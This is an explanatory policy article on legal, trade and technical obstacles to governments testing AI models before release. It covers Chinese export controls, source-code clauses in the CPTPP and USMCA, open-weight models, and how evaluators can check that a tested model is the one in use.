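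The two countries also disagree about what rules China already has. Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions of the kind he was worried about. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that China had already built a fairly complete system of AI regulation and that the competition need not be zero-sum. Xiao is right that China regulates AI heavily. But China does not require chatbots to pass a test for dangerous cyber or biological abilities before launch, so Trump is partly right about this kind of rule.

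A narrow agreement between the United States and China is possible. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement demanded little of either side and required no inspections. A similarly modest next step might be for each country to test its own models by common methods and warn the other about serious incidents. Neither could check whether the other was being honest, but both would have a reason to report a failure that could spread across borders.

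### Would testing a Chinese model count as an export?

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

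Suppose AISI wanted to test an unreleased model from a Chinese developer, and the model was on the restricted list. Whether the test counted as an export would depend on the method:

- **An account on the developer's servers in China** would probably fall outside the controls, because AISI would use the model through an interface. A special version without refusals is less certain, since officials may have had ordinary commercial services in mind when they wrote the exemption.
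- **A copy of the weights sent to London** would almost certainly count. The exemption for public technology would not apply to a model that was still secret.
- **A secure enclave in London** might count as well, because the weights would leave China even though AISI could not read them.
- **A secure enclave in China** would keep the weights in the country, but AISI would have to trust a machine that somebody else could tamper with.

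The draft would let companies apply for a licence for foreign testing, and Beijing would decide case by case. It would also give a reluctant developer a good excuse to refuse. China's Data Security Law of 2021 could also stop a company from handing its logs to a foreign regulator, because it bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

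The United States can do much the same. Its June directive against foreign users of Anthropic's models shows how quickly it can turn foreigners' access into a national security matter. A treaty would therefore need a clause committing each member to license official tests.

### Trade agreements and source code

Many trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code. Software companies lobbied for these clauses because they feared that a country, particularly China, would demand their code as a condition of entering its market and then pass it to local rivals.

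Britain's most important commitment of this kind is in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which it joined in December 2024 and whose members include Japan and Canada. Article 14.17 begins, "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, source code". It applies to software owned by a person or company from another member, when a government makes transfer or access a condition for the software's "import, distribution, sale or use". The United States, Mexico and Canada have a similar clause in their agreement, the USMCA, which took effect in 2020.

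| | CPTPP Article 14.17 | USMCA Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments may not demand | Source code | Source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code" |
| Software covered | Mass-market software, excluding software used for critical infrastructure | All software |
| Exception for regulators | None to read the code, though a government may require changes to it | A "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |

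The USMCA protects more software but has the more useful exception. A regulator examining one named model would probably qualify for it, but a rule requiring every developer to file its code routinely might not, because the exception uses the word "specific". The exception also covers only courts and regulatory bodies, and AISI is neither, so under a clause like this a regulator would have to make the demand and then bring in AISI's staff to help.

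Both agreements also have general exceptions outside these articles. The broadest lets a member take any measure that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording leaves most of the judgment to the member, so it would be a strong defence for a test of cyberattack abilities but a weaker one for a test of whether a chatbot gives children bad advice.

### Are weights source code?

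The CPTPP does not define "source code", but programmers use the term for instructions that people write and can read. Model weights are not instructions of that kind. The USMCA also covers algorithms, which it defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", but it protects them only when they are expressed in source code. Weights are stored in a separate file, so they seem to fall outside the source code clauses of both agreements.

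A developer could argue that model weights serve the same function as handwritten code in other software, and that the negotiators would have protected them if they had thought of it. No trade tribunal seems to have ruled on whether the agreements' source code protections cover weights. If they don't, the result is rather odd, because the agreements protect the code of a simple filter better than they protect a developer's most valuable secret. Companies will probably ask for future agreements to mention weights explicitly.

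### How the American position changed

The United States was once the main advocate of source code clauses and proposed one at the World Trade Organization in 2019. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for that proposal and for others on the free flow of data. Its trade office said that countries needed "policy space" while they debated how to regulate technology. The text negotiators published in July 2024 has no source code clause. The withdrawal did not change existing agreements, so Article 19.16 still binds the United States.

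The Trump administration has gone back to restricting such demands, this time in deals with individual countries. An agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. "Proprietary knowledge" would cover weights much more clearly than "source code" does. The G20 ministers' statement of September 2026 also lists involuntary technology transfer requirements among unnecessary barriers to markets. A test on the developer's own computers would hardly count as a technology transfer, but a law that gave officials a copy of the weights might.

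This matters because Britain and the United States agreed in May 2025 to negotiate rules on digital trade as part of a wider economic deal. If Britain accepted the Malaysian wording, OpenAI and Anthropic could ask the US government to challenge a British duty of access as a breach of treaty. They cannot do this under the CPTPP, because the United States is not a member. The USMCA's wording would do less harm. British negotiators could also ask for a sentence stating that a public body may evaluate AI models, including their weights, as long as it keeps them confidential.

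The EU's experience suggests that trade clauses restricting government demands for source code need not prevent a law requiring access to AI models. The EU's agreements with Japan and Britain both contain such clauses, but the AI Act still lets the European Commission request source code. The agreement with Britain includes an exception for regulators that protect people's safety online.

### Article 14.17 applied to a British duty

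Suppose a British law bars every developer from launching a model until it has given a regulator an account for using the model without filters, the model's weights, and the filters' source code. Cohere, a Canadian developer, refuses and asks Canada to object under the CPTPP.

1. Cohere qualifies for protection because Canada is a member. OpenAI would not qualify, unless perhaps it moved ownership of its software to a company in Canada or Japan.
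2. The law makes access a condition of sale, since it bans the launch until the developer complies.
3. Britain could reply that the model is not mass-market software, because Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments. This argument would not work for a popular chatbot.
4. Only the filters' code is clearly source code. The weights probably are not, and an account certainly is not, so two of the three demands would most likely survive.
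5. Britain could then rely on the security exception for the filters' code, provided that it could connect the inspection to national security.
6. If Britain lost and kept the law anyway, Canada could withdraw trade benefits, for example by raising tariffs. The ruling would not cancel the law in British courts, and Cohere would still have to obey it.

A legislator could avoid most of this dispute by letting evaluators switch the filters on and off and test them. Officials could then ask for the code only when investigating a particular problem. Evaluators would lose little, because testing a filter usually reveals more about how well it works than reading its code.

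### Open weights and companies that move

A developer with no office or customers in Britain can publish a model's weights on a foreign website, and only the developer's own government can reliably require a test before release. For the leading Chinese open-weight models, that is the Chinese government.

Other governments could still limit ordinary use by barring cloud companies from hosting a powerful model that no recognised evaluator had tested, and barring businesses from building products on it. This would reduce accidents, since most people use AI through a company's service. It would do very little to stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy and rented chips to run it.

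The risk that companies will relocate to avoid testing is smaller than it seems. A company can move its legal headquarters quickly, but its researchers and data centers are much harder to move, and a duty based on where it sold the model would still apply after the move. Governments already regulate ships in a similar way. Owners can register a ship in a country with lax standards, so in 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, wherever they were registered. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and owners can avoid these inspections only by staying away from all of those ports.

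Unlike a shipowner, an AI developer can profit from a model without bringing it to any foreign market. It might use the model to speed up its own research, for instance. A duty based on sales would not cover that use.

### Is the inspected model the one in use?

Even a cooperative developer could pass a test with one model and then run another. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an emissions test and relaxed them in normal driving. The company had installed the software in about 11 million cars by 2015, when American regulators exposed it after university researchers had measured emissions on ordinary roads.

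Evaluators could copy the researchers' approach by buying ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the answers with those from the official test. This works reasonably well. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those produced by Meta's published weights. The cause may often have been harmless, such as compression to save money, but an evaluator would still want to know, because compression can also change how a model behaves.

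The method would probably miss a model that differed only in rare situations, and it cannot check copies the developer keeps for its own staff. A digital fingerprint of the weights is more exact, but someone has to take it on the machine that is serving customers. Enclaves could do this automatically and sign the result. The largest models run on thousands of chips in many data centers, and developers update them often, so an inspector would need a continuous record rather than a single certificate.

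### Which obstacles could law or technology remove?

The table puts the obstacles in rough order, from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

| Obstacle | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code clauses | Law, through careful drafting and clear exceptions | Uncertainty about weights |
| Relocation | Law, by tying the duty to sales | Models that a company only uses itself |
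| Switched models | Technology, with a law that makes developers use it | Rare behaviors and hidden internal copies |
| Weak bargaining position | A political decision by several countries to act together | No right to enter American or Chinese laboratories |
| Chinese export controls | A political decision to license tests, which enclaves might make easier | Beijing's power to refuse |
| American opposition | A political decision by the president, and by the Senate for a treaty | The next president's power to withdraw from an executive agreement |
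| Rivalry between the United States and China | Political decisions in both capitals at about the same time | Suspicion that the other side is cheating |
| Open-weight models | A political decision by the home government, and only before publication | Every copy already downloaded |

British officials seem to have a similar view of what they can achieve. According to Enikos's summary of Politico's reporting, Britain's first task is the fairly modest one of getting the G20 to agree on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Standards could settle what "white-box access" means or how to take a model's fingerprint, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to admit an inspector, but all the political obstacles would remain.

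According to the same summary, Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But the campaign against bank secrecy relied on national law as well as consensus. In 2010 the United States passed a law that made foreign banks report their American customers or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the country. The OECD based its 2014 standard partly on that system.

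Britain intends to secure an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter. This gives the United States and China a good deal of influence over whether Britain ever legislates. Waiting makes some sense, because Britain lacks the market power that made the American banking law work. The EU comes much closer to having that power, and its AI law is already in force.
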